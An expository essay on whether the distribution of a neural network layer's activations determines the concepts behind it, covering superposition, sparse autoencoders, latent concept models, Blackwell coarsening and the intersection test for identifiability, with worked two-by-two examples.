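# Whether the distribution of neural features determines the concepts behind it

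## Background: neural features, concepts and the question of uniqueness

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. For a given input x, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, the list at a chosen layer is a vector z = Φ(x), called the layer's activation vector. Here Φ stands for all the computation up to that point, such as the first ten layers of an image classifier. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the insides of trained networks, tries to work out which numbers in this vector, or which combinations of them, represent things like a cat in the picture or Arabic script in the text. One family of methods turns the activation vector into a list of such things, called the layer's concepts. Statisticians use the term identifiability for the question of whether there is only one such list to find.

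In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) call the activation vector z, which has p coordinates, the "neural features" and the hidden quantities behind it "concepts". Most interpretability papers use "feature" for the hidden quantities instead. Squires and Ravikumar's usage suits the question better because it separates what can be measured from what is inferred.

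### Why single coordinates are hard to read

The obvious way to interpret z is one coordinate at a time, but this works only for some coordinates, which are often called neurons. Some neurons respond to a single recognizable feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve detectors in the early layers of the vision model InceptionV1. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 is active on both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

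Part of the explanation is that in some layers, nothing in the architecture distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions. Word embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents words, are an example. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can multiply them by a random invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that follow by M⁻¹, without changing the network's behavior, even though all the coordinates change. There is therefore no reason to expect meaning to line up with the axes in such layers. Other layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which does make the axes special, but polysemantic neurons occur in those layers too.

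According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own direction in the p-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap slightly. Only p directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with p. The overlap causes interference, because a concept that is present also produces a weak signal along neighbouring directions, as if their concepts were faintly present. Sparsity limits this interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if each concept is absent from nearly all inputs, most of the possible collisions never occur at the same time. Under this hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a single coordinate axis overlaps with several concept directions.

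Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a small network to compress five quantities of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the quantities were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it kept four, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions within each pair. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

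It is therefore settled that networks can do this, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, as a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and receives four equally common, mutually exclusive kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next word perfectly for A and splits its probability evenly among the other three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Polysemantic neurons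 are still a reason to look for features in directions other than individual neurons, though Barez and colleagues mention recent evidence that individual neurons in the wide inner layers of language models are fairly interpretable. But polysemantic neurons do not guarantee that there are more interpretable directions than neurons.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes the hypothesis at its word. It is a small second network, which researchers train on a large sample of activation vectors from the first. One pass goes as follows. An encoder multiplies z by a matrix, adds offsets and replaces every negative result with zero:

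a = ReLU(W(z − b) + b′).

The result a is the code. It is usually much longer than z, and nearly all its entries are zero. The SAE then rebuilds the neural features as ẑ = Da + b, where the columns of the dictionary D are called atoms and each entry of a is the weight of one atom. Training uses no labels and adjusts W, D and the offsets to make the squared error ‖z − ẑ‖² small, with a penalty on the sum of the code's entries to keep most of them at zero. Some newer versions instead keep only the k largest entries.

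Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. They tried to name atoms by inspecting the inputs on which each had a large weight. They named one atom "Arabic script". Text in that script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the atom was active. No single neuron behaved like this atom. When they removed its contribution from z, the network's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. This is some evidence that the network uses what the atom represents, since the SAE was trained only on activations, without information about how the rest of the network used them.

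Given results like this, it is natural to call the atoms the network's concepts. On the modest reading, this means that the atoms are a good vocabulary for describing z. The strong reading is that the representation is made of these atoms, so any correct analysis would find the same ones. Bricken and colleagues ask whether such units are real or "just a convenient post-hoc description". They say they are agnostic, but lean towards thinking the units are real because similar atoms turned up in a second network.

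Elhage and colleagues touch on the difficulty in passing. Cat and car, they write, are two features, whereas cat+car and cat−car seem to be mixtures of features. Most people would agree. But suppose a layer represents the amount of cat, c₁, along a direction g₁ and the amount of car, c₂, along a direction g₂, so that z = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂. Now put s = c₁ + c₂ and t = c₁ − c₂. It is equally true, for every input, that

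z = s·(g₁ + g₂)/2 + t·(g₁ − g₂)/2.

Someone who starts from s and t can say that cat is the mixture, because it is half of s + t. Both accounts fit the vector z exactly, so if cat and car are the real concepts, something other than the fit must make them so.

### Concepts as hidden causes

Squires and Ravikumar make the question precise by treating concepts as unobserved causes. One process draws values for the concepts, a second turns those values into neural features, and the researcher sees only the features. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply the same setup to images. Hidden variables determine that a scene contains an elephant and a pink ball, the scene produces an image, and a network maps the image to an activation vector. They found that adding the vector for a picture of an elephant to the vector for a picture of a pink ball gives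 something close to the vector for a picture of both, which is not true of the raw pixels. This is what one would expect if the overall mapping from concepts to features were roughly additive.

Klindt and colleagues admit that positing such a process is controversial, and compare it to positing a Platonic reality. The worry is fair. A sceptic may prefer to treat concepts as quantities computable from the input, and Klindt and colleagues argue that their theory also applies to that view. But the sceptic still has to explain why the concepts are these quantities and not others.

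The feature distribution P gives the probability that z lands in each region of its space when each possible input appears as often as it really occurs. In practice, researchers only have a finite sample from P. The population setting is an idealisation in which they know P exactly. The question is whether P then determines the concepts.

The distribution of neural features does not determine the concepts down to the last detail, but some of the ambiguity is harmless. A permutation only changes the order of the concepts, and a rescaling only changes a concept's units or flips its sign. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object's horizontal position, which could run from left to right or from right to left, with no sensible way to choose. Permutations and rescalings are special cases of linear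 maps, which make each new quantity a weighted sum of the old ones. Other linear maps mix the concepts together, for example by replacing cat and car with cat+car and cat−car. Recovering the concepts up to permutation and rescaling is therefore enough for most purposes, but a theorem that recovers them only up to an arbitrary linear map leaves open which directions are the concepts, and that is what people train an SAE to find out.

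An SAE can return the wrong atoms for at least three reasons. First, the sample may be too small, which more data would fix: with Arabic at 0.13 per cent, a few hundred tokens might contain none of it. Second, the fitting procedure may miss an answer that the data do contain, which a better method would fix. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports a case of this in artificial data built from a known dictionary. Two training runs agreed on only about half of the atoms active on an input, but agreement became almost complete when a five-step encoder replaced the usual one-step encoder. Third, two accounts may fit the data equally well, as with the cats and cars. Neither more data nor a better method helps there, because both accounts yield the same z on every input and hence the same P. Only this third problem remains in the population setting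 with unlimited computing power, and it is the subject of identifiability theory. Removing it requires an assumption, for instance that the concepts are sparse, or a new kind of evidence.

### What an edit does under two extractors

The ambiguity would matter less if people only looked at concepts. They also use them to change what a network does, a practice known as steering. Write h for the concept extractor, the rule that goes from neural features back to concept values, and f_c for the edit someone wants to make to the concepts, such as setting one of them to zero. Squires and Ravikumar translate this into an edit on the neural features:

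f_z = h⁻¹ ∘ f_c ∘ h.

Read from right to left, the formula describes extracting the concepts, changing them, and converting the result back. The extractor h must be invertible. In an SAE, the encoder serves as h and the dictionary approximates h⁻¹. Since the formula uses both h and its inverse, a different extractor gives a different edit.

For example, suppose z is currently (3, 1). One extractor assumes the concept directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and gets the concept values 3 and 1. Another assumes (1, 0) and (1, 1), and gets 2 and 1, since 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1). Both reproduce z perfectly, and they even agree on the direction of the first concept. But removing that concept changes z to (0, 1) under the first extractor and to (1, 1) under the second. If the first extractor is right and the concept is a piece of dangerous knowledge, someone who used the second to delete it would remove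 only two thirds of it. Since both extractors fit the activations equally well, the fit can't be used to tell which one is right.

Permuting or rescaling the concepts does not cause this problem. Setting a concept to zero has the same effect on z regardless of the concept's position in the list or its units. To set it to 5 after rescaling, the user only has to convert the 5 to the new units.

### Getting the same answer and getting the right one

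Researchers often check an SAE by training it again and comparing the results. This is a weaker test than checking whether the atoms are the true concepts, and Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish the two properties. A method is statistically identifiable if, on unlimited data, every solution that minimises its loss yields the same representation, up to some simple class of transformations and within a tolerance ε. It is structurally identifiable if every such solution matches a particular hidden variable in the process that generated the data, again up to simple transformations and within ε.

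The second property implies the first. If two solutions each lie within ε of the truth once their concepts are in the right order and units, they lie within 2ε of each other. The converse is false, as the cats and cars example shows. Suppose that the two directions are perpendicular and of equal length, that the amounts of cat and car vary equally, and that the two tend to appear in the same pictures. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most, will then return g₁ + g₂ first and g₁ − g₂ second. It will return the same answer on every run, apart from signs, even though both directions mix cat and car.

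Anyone can measure repeatability, whereas no one has a list of a real network's true concepts to compare results with. That is why Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello settle for repeatability in their work on SAEs, as a "pre-requisite" for the stronger property. It is most useful for catching errors, since two lists of concepts that differ by more than order and units cannot both be correct. Squires and Ravikumar cite reports that training the same SAE from different random seeds can produce very different extractors. Such a result is not enough to determine whether the differences come from the sample, the fitting procedure or the existence of several explanations that fit equally well.

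## The formal model, and why the feature distribution alone does not fix it

We need to define an explanation before we can ask whether several fit the same neural features. Squires and Ravikumar define one as a latent concept model, a pair M = (Q, K). The concept distribution Q gives the probability of each combination c of concept values. The mixing kernel K is the rule that turns concept values into neural features. This rule may involve chance, so K(z | c) is the probability of getting the features z when the concepts have the values c.

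A layer normally gives the same z for the same input, but the model still includes noise because a list of concepts rarely describes the whole input. Two photographs can agree on every listed concept, with a cat and no car in both, and still produce different activation vectors because the light falls differently. K has to cover such differences, so "noise" here means any variation the list of concepts leaves out.

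To get the feature distribution, draw concept values from Q and then draw features from K:

P(z) = Σ_c K(z | c) Q(c),

with an integral in place of the sum when the concepts are continuous. The shorthand is P = KQ. With finitely many values this is ordinary matrix multiplication. Q is a column of probabilities, and each column of K shows how one concept value spreads its probability over the possible features.

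The concept extractor goes in the opposite direction, by Bayes' rule:

H(c | z) = K(z | c) Q(c) / P(z).

This is a posterior, which gives the probabilities that someone who accepted the model would assign to the concept values after seeing z. A concept value gets a high probability if it is common under Q and often leads to z under K. If K is deterministic and maps different concept values to different features, all the probability falls on a single c, and H reduces to the function h that steering relies on.

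For example, let the concepts be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let K multiply them by a matrix G with linearly independent columns. The features are then normal with covariance GGᵀ, and H undoes the multiplication. Rotating the concepts first changes G but not GGᵀ, so different choices of G can give the same feature distribution. An SAE corresponds roughly to a different choice of Q and K, in which Q produces only sparse codes and K multiplies them by the dictionary.

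Two latent concept models are feature equivalent if they produce the same P. The idea is much older than its use on neural networks. In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) paired a distribution of unobserved variables with a relation linking them to the observed ones, and took their examples from economics and psychology. They too worked in the population setting, and wrote that anything the observed distribution does not imply "is not a possible object of statistical inference".

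### Two explanations that fit everything

Under these definitions, every feature distribution P has at least two explanations. In the first, the concepts are the features themselves, so Q is P, K copies c into z unchanged, and the extractor returns z. In the second, there is a single concept that never varies, K draws z from P, and the extractor returns the same constant for every z.

Both models reproduce P exactly, but neither is useful. The copying model just returns the coordinates that people wanted to interpret, and the constant model attributes everything to noise.

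Reconstruction error separates the copy from the constant concept, but not helpfully, because a researcher who judged by it alone would choose the copy. The copy reconstructs every z exactly. With the constant concept, the best guess is the average activation vector, so the mean squared error equals the total variance of z.

### The two-by-two example

Even if we dismiss these two models as unusual, sensible explanations can still disagree with each other. Squires and Ravikumar give a very small example in which z can take only two values, u and v. For instance, z could represent a unit that is either silent (u) or active (v).

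In Model 1, the concept has the value a₁ with probability 3/4 and b₁ with probability 1/4. The value a₁ leads to u with probability 2/3 and to v with probability 1/3, while b₁ always leads to v. (The main text of the paper prints this kernel transposed; its appendix has the version used here.) The feature distribution is

P(u) = 3/4 · 2/3 + 1/4 · 0 = 1/2,
P(v) = 3/4 · 1/3 + 1/4 · 1 = 1/2.

In Model 2, the values a₂ and b₂ each have probability 1/2, a₂ always leads to u, and b₂ always leads to v. So u and v again each have probability 1/2, and the two models are feature equivalent.

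Their extractors differ. On seeing u, both are certain of the first concept value, since b₁ and b₂ never lead to u. On seeing v, Bayes' rule gives, for Model 1,

H(a₁ | v) = (1/3 · 3/4) / (1/2) = 1/2,

and therefore 1/2 for b₁ as well. Under Model 2, b₂ is certain. Renaming the concept values does not help, because no renaming turns an even split into a certainty.

Suppose b₁ stands for Arabic text and a₁ for all other text. Under Model 1, a quarter of the inputs are Arabic, and the unit is active on all of them. It is also active on a third of the other inputs, for reasons the concept does not cover, so when the unit is active, the odds that the text is Arabic are even. Under Model 2, the unit is active exactly when its concept has the value b₂, so seeing it active leaves no uncertainty about the concept. Reading the inputs would help to decide between the two models, but P does not contain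 that evidence.

There are many more candidates. Let the first concept value lead to u with any probability α above 1/2, and the second with any probability β below 1/2. If the first value occurs with probability

q = (1/2 − β) / (α − β),

then qα + (1 − q)β = 1/2, as required. Model 1 has α = 2/3 and β = 0, and Model 2 has α = 1 and β = 0. The feature distribution supplies only one number here, P(u), while a model with a two-valued concept has three numbers to set, so two of them remain free. Richer features supply more numbers, but they also admit richer models, and the copying and constant models remain available however rich the features are.

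### Moving randomness between the concepts and the mixing

Models 1 and 2 differ in where they put the randomness. In Model 2 all of it is in the concept, whereas in Model 1 some of it is in the mixing. Squires and Ravikumar describe such shifts with a relation that they call Blackwell coarsening. Take two models M = (Q, K) and M′ = (Q′, K′), and a transition T that turns concept values of M into concept values of M′, possibly at random. M is Blackwell coarser than M′ under T if two conditions hold:

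1. Q′ = TQ.
2. K = K′T, except perhaps on concept values that have probability zero under Q.

The first condition means that converting the concepts of M with T gives the concept distribution of M′. The second means that applying K has the same effect as converting the concepts with T and then applying K′. Any randomness in T is therefore part of the mixing in M but part of the concepts in M′.

The name refers to the statistician David Blackwell, who asked in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) when the result of one experiment is good enough to simulate another. He called one experiment sufficient for a second if a randomizing step, applied to the first result, yields something with the same distribution as the second result, whatever the true state of the world. Squires and Ravikumar instead put the randomizing step between the two sets of concepts.

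Coarsening guarantees feature equivalence, and the proof takes one line:

KQ = (K′T)Q = K′(TQ) = K′Q′.

The first step uses condition 2 and the last uses condition 1. The middle step holds because a chain of random steps can be bracketed in any way, as in matrix multiplication. The left-hand side is the feature distribution of M and the right-hand side is that of M′.

In the example, Model 1 is coarser than Model 2. The mixing in Model 2 is deterministic, so all the randomness in K must come from T. T sends a₁ to a₂ with probability 2/3 and to b₂ with probability 1/3, and it always sends b₁ to b₂. Condition 1 holds because a₂ then has probability 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2. Condition 2 holds because applying T and then the mixing of Model 2 sends a₁ and b₁ to u and v with exactly the probabilities in K. The reverse relation fails because a₂ always leads to u, while no concept value in Model 1 leads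 to u with probability above 2/3, and choosing at random between a₁ and b₁ cannot exceed that maximum.

The two models that fit any feature distribution are the extremes of this relation: the copying model, which treats all variation in the features as concept, and the constant model, which treats it all as noise. Any model (Q, K) that produces P is coarser than the copying model. With K as the transition, KQ = P gives condition 1, and condition 2 holds because copying the output of K changes nothing. The constant model is coarser than (Q, K), because its transition draws concept values from Q, and passing them through K gives P.

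Squires and Ravikumar describe the relation as a trade-off between measurement uncertainty, which the coarser model emphasizes, and natural variability, which the finer one emphasizes. They add that the finer model's concept distribution has higher entropy, so its concepts are less predictable. This holds in the example, where the entropy rises from about 0.81 bits in Model 1 to 1 bit in Model 2, but it does not follow from the two conditions in general. A counterexample replaces the constant concept with a coin toss that has no influence on z. The coin model is coarser than the constant model, under the transition that discards the coin, yet its concepts have one bit more entropy. The trade-off is therefore best read as a description of models without such idle concepts.

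A transition can also be deterministic. If it is also invertible, no randomness moves between the concepts and the mixing, and each model is coarser than the other. The cats and cars example has such a transition, from (c₁, c₂) to (c₁ + c₂, c₁ − c₂). Banning noise from the mixing therefore does not make the concepts unique, because one can recode them with any invertible function, build the inverse into K, and leave P unchanged. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) study this kind of ambiguity in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*. They assume that the noise has a fixed distribution and enters in a fixed way, so randomness cannot move between the concepts and the noise, and only the recodings remain. This assumption may not hold for a real layer, where the noise is whatever the chosen concepts leave out.

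### Equivalent models with no order between them

Squires and Ravikumar show that feature-equivalent models cannot all be ranked from coarse to fine, so choosing between them takes more than a single decision about how much detail to count as concept. To see this, we can compare Model 1 with a Model 3, in which a₃ and b₃ have probability 1/2 each. The value a₃ leads to u with probability 3/4 and b₃ does so with probability 1/4, so P(u) = 1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/2 again.

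| | Probabilities of the concept values a, b | Probability of u given a, b | Extractor's probabilities for a, b on seeing v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Model 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Model 3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 |

Model 1 is not coarser than Model 3. A transition would have to replace b₁ with a random choice between a₃ and b₃ that never leads to u, but every such choice leads to u with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Solving K = K′T confirms this, since the only solution would send b₁ to a₃ with probability −1/2. Model 3 is not coarser than Model 1 either. A transition would have to replace a₃ with a random choice between a₁ and b₁ that leads to u with probability 3/4, but no such choice exceeds 2/3. Here the equations would require sending a₃ to b₁ with probability −1/8.

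Neither Model 1 nor Model 3 is simply the noisier one. Model 1 has no noise for one concept value and a good deal for the other, while Model 3 has a moderate amount for both. Both are coarser than Model 2, but they move randomness out of the concept in different ways. Blackwell coarsening is therefore sufficient for feature equivalence, but not necessary unless one restricts the mixing kernels. Squires and Ravikumar call their condition for this Blackwell reducibility.

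### What an answer has to name

Without restrictions, then, P never determines the concepts. Anyone who claims that it does must specify which latent concept models they are considering (the model class) and which changes to a model count as harmless. A model M in the class is identifiable up to those changes if every feature-equivalent model in the class differs from M only by those changes.

The answer can also depend on M itself, as an example from Koopmans and Reiersol shows. Two hidden quantities lie on a straight line with unknown slope, and a researcher observes each with normally distributed error. If the hidden quantities are also normal, every slope fits the observed distribution exactly, given a suitable choice of variances. If they are not, under mild conditions only one slope fits. Both cases belong to the same model class. The observed distribution is normal only in the first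 case, so the researcher can in principle tell from the data whether the slope is identifiable.

It is easy to get uniqueness by restricting the class of models. In the two-by-two example, suppose we allow only noiseless mixing in which different concept values lead to different features. Model 2 is then the only explanation, up to the names of the concept values. If we instead allow any concept distribution but require the mixing kernel of Model 1, then Q must be (3/4, 1/4), and Model 1 is the only explanation. Both restrictions yield valid uniqueness theorems, but the theorems imply different meanings for an active unit, so the choice of class needs a defence. Koopmans and Reiersol insist that this defence should come from prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly from simplicity, and not from a wish to have an identifiable answer.

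The data can sometimes help defend an assumption. They can test it if it rules out some feature distributions that would otherwise be possible. The kernel of Model 1 cannot produce a P(u) above 2/3, so observing u nine times out of ten in the long run would refute it. But noiseless mixing is compatible with every distribution over u and v, so no amount of data on z could count against it. It also doesn't help much if the resulting concepts look familiar. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a recognizable label is not evidence that the assumptions of an identifiability theorem hold for a network's activations.

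Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest letting the intended use decide which changes are harmless. They call a task identifiable if its result is the same for all models in the class that produce the same P. Someone who only wants to generate artificial activation vectors does not need a unique model, because feature-equivalent models generate them with the same frequencies. Feature equivalence is not enough for deleting a concept, as the steering example showed.

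This approach also doesn't require believing that the true concepts exist somewhere inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats "ground-truth" variables as reference points for stating which distinctions an interpreter could recover, given the assumptions and evidence. On this reading, identifiability theory provides a class of equivalent descriptions, "not a unique ontology of concepts". This is reasonable, but it makes the choice of which changes count as harmless more important. If switching from Model 1 to Model 2 counted as harmless, the concept in the two-by-two example would immediately be identifiable, but nobody could say whether an active unit meant b or an even chance of a.

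## The intersection test for uniqueness

Checking directly that a model is unique would mean comparing it with every other model in its class, which may contain infinitely many concept distributions and mixing kernels. Squires and Ravikumar replace this comparison with two smaller questions, one about the concept distributions and one about the mixing kernels. Their method applies to classes that rule out shifts of randomness between the concepts and the mixing, like the one between Models 1 and 2.

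### A relation with three terms

Identifiability is a relation between a model class, a set of harmless changes and a particular model M. If it holds for every M in the class, we call the class itself identifiable up to those changes. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, start from the strictest version, in which no change is harmless and two models with the same P must be identical, but they concede that this is very hard to achieve. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, use the looser version, in which any equivalence relation can replace equality.

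The word "equivalence" limits which changes can count as harmless. Doing nothing must be harmless, every harmless change must have a harmless inverse, and one harmless change followed by another must be harmless too. Permutations and rescalings meet these conditions, but rescalings of at most 10 per cent do not, because two in a row can change the scale by 21 per cent. Mathematicians call a set of invertible maps a group if it meets these conditions.

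The appropriate group depends on the use. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider someone who extracts the concepts, adds an amount δ to one of them and converts the result back to features. Two equivalent models give the same edited features only if adding δ before the transition between the models has the same result as adding it after. If this has to hold for every δ and every concept, the transition can only add constants. So even if the transition only rescales the concepts, adding 2 to the seventh concept can give different features in the two models unless the units are specified.

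Kivva and colleagues also distinguish between identifying Q alone and identifying the pair (Q, K), which is needed for steering. In the earlier example of independent normal concepts with linear mixing, we know Q from the start, but we know K and the concept extractor only up to a rotation.

### One shared base kernel

Squires and Ravikumar call a class of mixing kernels Blackwell reducible if every kernel K in it consists of two steps:

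K = Bφ.

In the first step, a function φ sends each concept value to a point in some intermediate space. It must be injective, meaning that different concept values go to different points, and it can differ from one kernel to the next. In the second step, a base kernel B turns the point into features, possibly at random. All kernels in the class share the same B, and B must never merge two distributions. That is, if R and R′ are different distributions over the intermediate points, then BR and BR′ must be different feature distributions. (This only has to hold for distributions that can arise from the first step.)

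B can still blur individual points, so that a single z is not enough to identify which point it came from. The distribution of z only has to determine the distribution of the points.

The simplest example is noiseless mixing with an injective function g. Here φ is g, the intermediate points are the features, and B copies them, so it merges nothing.

Another example is mixing with known Gaussian noise, z = g(c) + ε, where ε is independent of the concepts and has a normal distribution with mean zero and known covariance matrix Σ. Now φ is g, and B adds the noise. To see that B merges nothing, we can use the characteristic function of a distribution R, which is the average of exp(i tᵀr) over points r drawn from R, as a function of t. It determines R completely. Adding independent noise multiplies the characteristic functions, so

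ψ_BR(t) = exp(−tᵀΣt/2) · ψ_R(t).

The exponential factor is never zero, so we can divide by it to recover ψ_R, and hence R, but only if we know Σ. For example, z is normal with variance 2 if a single concept and the noise each have variance 1, and also if the concept has variance 1.5 and the noise has variance 0.5. A class that does not fix the noise variance is therefore not Blackwell reducible.

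In the third example, a Gaussian mixture, the concept has finitely many values, and each value c produces normally distributed features with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. No two values share both. The map φ sends c to the pair (μ_c, Σ_c), and B draws z from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance. To show that B merges nothing, Squires and Ravikumar use a 1968 theorem by Yakowitz and Spragins, which states that two finite mixtures of normal distributions are equal only if they have the same components with the same weights.

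The word "finite" matters because a wide normal distribution is also an infinite mixture of narrower ones, as *Identifiability of infinite location-scale Gaussian mixtures* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) points out. For instance, mixing normal distributions with variance 1 whose means also vary normally with variance 1 gives a normal distribution with variance 2. The same feature distribution can therefore come from one concept value with broad features or from a continuum of values with narrow features. For one-dimensional features, the paper shows that uniqueness always fails if the permitted pairs of mean and variance fill even a small region of the plane. Uniqueness can hold on thinner sets, for example if the mean is a continuous function of the variance over a closed, bounded range.

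The kernels of Models 1 and 2 in the two-by-two example fail the condition. Suppose they shared a base kernel B. The first step of Model 1 sends a₁ and b₁ to two different points, which gives a distribution R with weights 3/4 and 1/4. The first step of Model 2 gives a distribution R′ with weights 1/2 and 1/2. R and R′ differ whatever the points are, because their weights differ. But both models produce u and v with equal probability, so BR = BR′, which means B maps two different distributions to the same one.

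When the concept and the features each take only two values, the condition is very restrictive. Suppose there were three intermediate points, each leading to u with some probability. If two of these probabilities were equal, B would not distinguish those two points. If all three differed, some mixture of the outer two points would give the same features as the middle one. So there can be only two points, and the class can contain only one kernel and its relabelled copy. Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe a related obstacle for discrete features: if a unit is active with probability f(c), its distribution determines only the average of f(c). Activation vectors with continuous coordinates carry more information.

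### Equivalent models differ by a recoding

By Theorem 4.1 of Squires and Ravikumar, if the mixing kernels come from a Blackwell reducible class, then any two feature-equivalent models M = (Q, K) and M′ = (Q′, K′) are linked by an injective transition τ, with Q′ = τQ and K = K′τ.

1. Write K = Bφ and K′ = Bφ′. Since both models produce P, B(φQ) = B(φ′Q′).
2. B never merges two distributions, so φQ = φ′Q′. Call this shared distribution R.
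3. R gives probability one to the points that φ reaches, and also to the points that φ′ reaches. It therefore gives probability one to the points that both reach. From any of these we can go back through φ′, so we can set τ = φ′⁻¹ ∘ φ. This leaves out only concept values with a total probability of zero. The map τ is injective because φ and φ′⁻¹ are.
4. By construction φ′τ = φ, so K′τ = Bφ′τ = Bφ = K.
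5. Applying τ to Q gives φ′⁻¹(φQ) = φ′⁻¹(R) = Q′.

The last two steps are the two conditions for Blackwell coarsening, with a deterministic transition. The same argument with M and M′ exchanged gives coarsening in the other direction. So no randomness has moved between the concepts and the mixing. M′ assigns τ(c) the same distribution of features that M assigns the concept value c.

The extractors match in the same way. If the concepts have finitely many values, Bayes' rule gives

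H′(τ(c) | z) = K′(z | τ(c)) Q′(τ(c)) / P(z) = K(z | c) Q(c) / P(z) = H(c | z).

Someone who uses M′ instead of M will therefore get the same probabilities, attached to recoded concept values. The choice of extractor is harmless if the recoding is harmless, but nothing so far guarantees that, because the map from cat and car to cat+car and cat−car is also an injective transition.

### The two sets of transitions

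Further assumptions have to exclude the harmful transitions. Let 𝒬 be the set of allowed concept distributions and 𝒦 a Blackwell reducible class of allowed mixing kernels, and suppose that the model class contains every pair of a Q from 𝒬 and a K from 𝒦. For a model M = (Q, K), define two sets:

- 𝒯_Q contains every transition τ for which τQ is still in 𝒬.
- 𝒯_K contains every transition τ for which K = K′τ for some K′ in 𝒦.

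A transition belongs to 𝒯_Q if the recoded concepts have an allowed distribution. It belongs to 𝒯_K if an allowed kernel can produce the original features from the recoded concepts. By the intersection theorem (Theorem 4.2), M is identifiable up to harmless changes if every transition that belongs to both sets is harmless.

Let M′ = (Q′, K′) be any model in the class that is feature equivalent to M. Theorem 4.1 gives a transition τ with Q′ = τQ and K = K′τ. This τ is in 𝒯_Q because Q′ is in 𝒬, and in 𝒯_K because K′ is in 𝒦. So M′ differs from M only by a harmless transition. To handle concept values of probability zero, Squires and Ravikumar also require that all distributions in 𝒬 give probability zero to the same sets and that φ be continuous. In what follows, two transitions count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero.

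Squires and Ravikumar state the theorem in this direction only, but the converse has a short proof. Suppose some harmful τ is in both sets. Let Q′ = τQ, which is in 𝒬, and take the K′ in 𝒦 for which K = K′τ. The pair M′ = (Q′, K′) is in the class, because the class contains every pair. M is Blackwell coarser than M′ under τ, so both produce P, and M′ is an equivalent rival. No harmless transition σ can also link M to M′. If one did, K′τ and K′σ would both equal K, so Bφ′τ = Bφ′σ. Since B gives different points different feature distributions and φ′ is injective, σ would equal τ, which is harmful. Any harmful transition in the overlap therefore yields an equivalent rival that makes M not identifiable.

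We can test a whole class at once by pooling the sets 𝒯_Q over all Q in 𝒬 and the sets 𝒯_K over all K in 𝒦. If the two pooled sets share no harmful transitions, every model in the class is identifiable. If they share any, at least one model is not identifiable, though the others may be. In the line-fitting example from Koopmans and Reiersol, the ambiguity arose only when the hidden quantities were normal.

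The noiseless version of the test comes from Xi and Bloem-Reddy. They prove that the transitions between equivalent models are exactly those in the overlap, so their version includes the converse. They also allow fixed noise, which already covers the known Gaussian case. Squires and Ravikumar add noise that depends on the concept value, as in a Gaussian mixture where each value has its own covariance. They also drop the requirement that all mixing functions in the class reach the same set of feature vectors. This helps when a layer has more coordinates than concepts. For example, two concept directions in a 512-dimensional layer span a plane, and a class that allows any two directions includes mixing functions that reach different planes.

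### How assumptions shrink the overlap

To apply the test to the cats and cars example, first suppose that the amounts of cat and car, c₁ and c₂, can have any distribution with positive density everywhere in the plane, and that the mixing is noiseless and can be any continuous injective function. The overlap is then very large. It includes, for example, the map from (c₁, c₂) to (c₁, c₂ + c₁²), because the recoded amounts still have positive density everywhere and a continuous function can undo the map. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) describes the same situation for generative neural networks, where the remaining ambiguity consists of general smooth invertible maps.

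Now assume the mixing is linear, z = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂, with non-parallel directions g₁ and g₂. If K and K′ are both linear and injective, a transition τ with K = K′τ must be linear too, so 𝒯_K now contains only the invertible linear maps. The assumption about Q excludes none of these. The intersection therefore still contains the map to cat+car and cat−car, and by the converse, that map yields a rival model.

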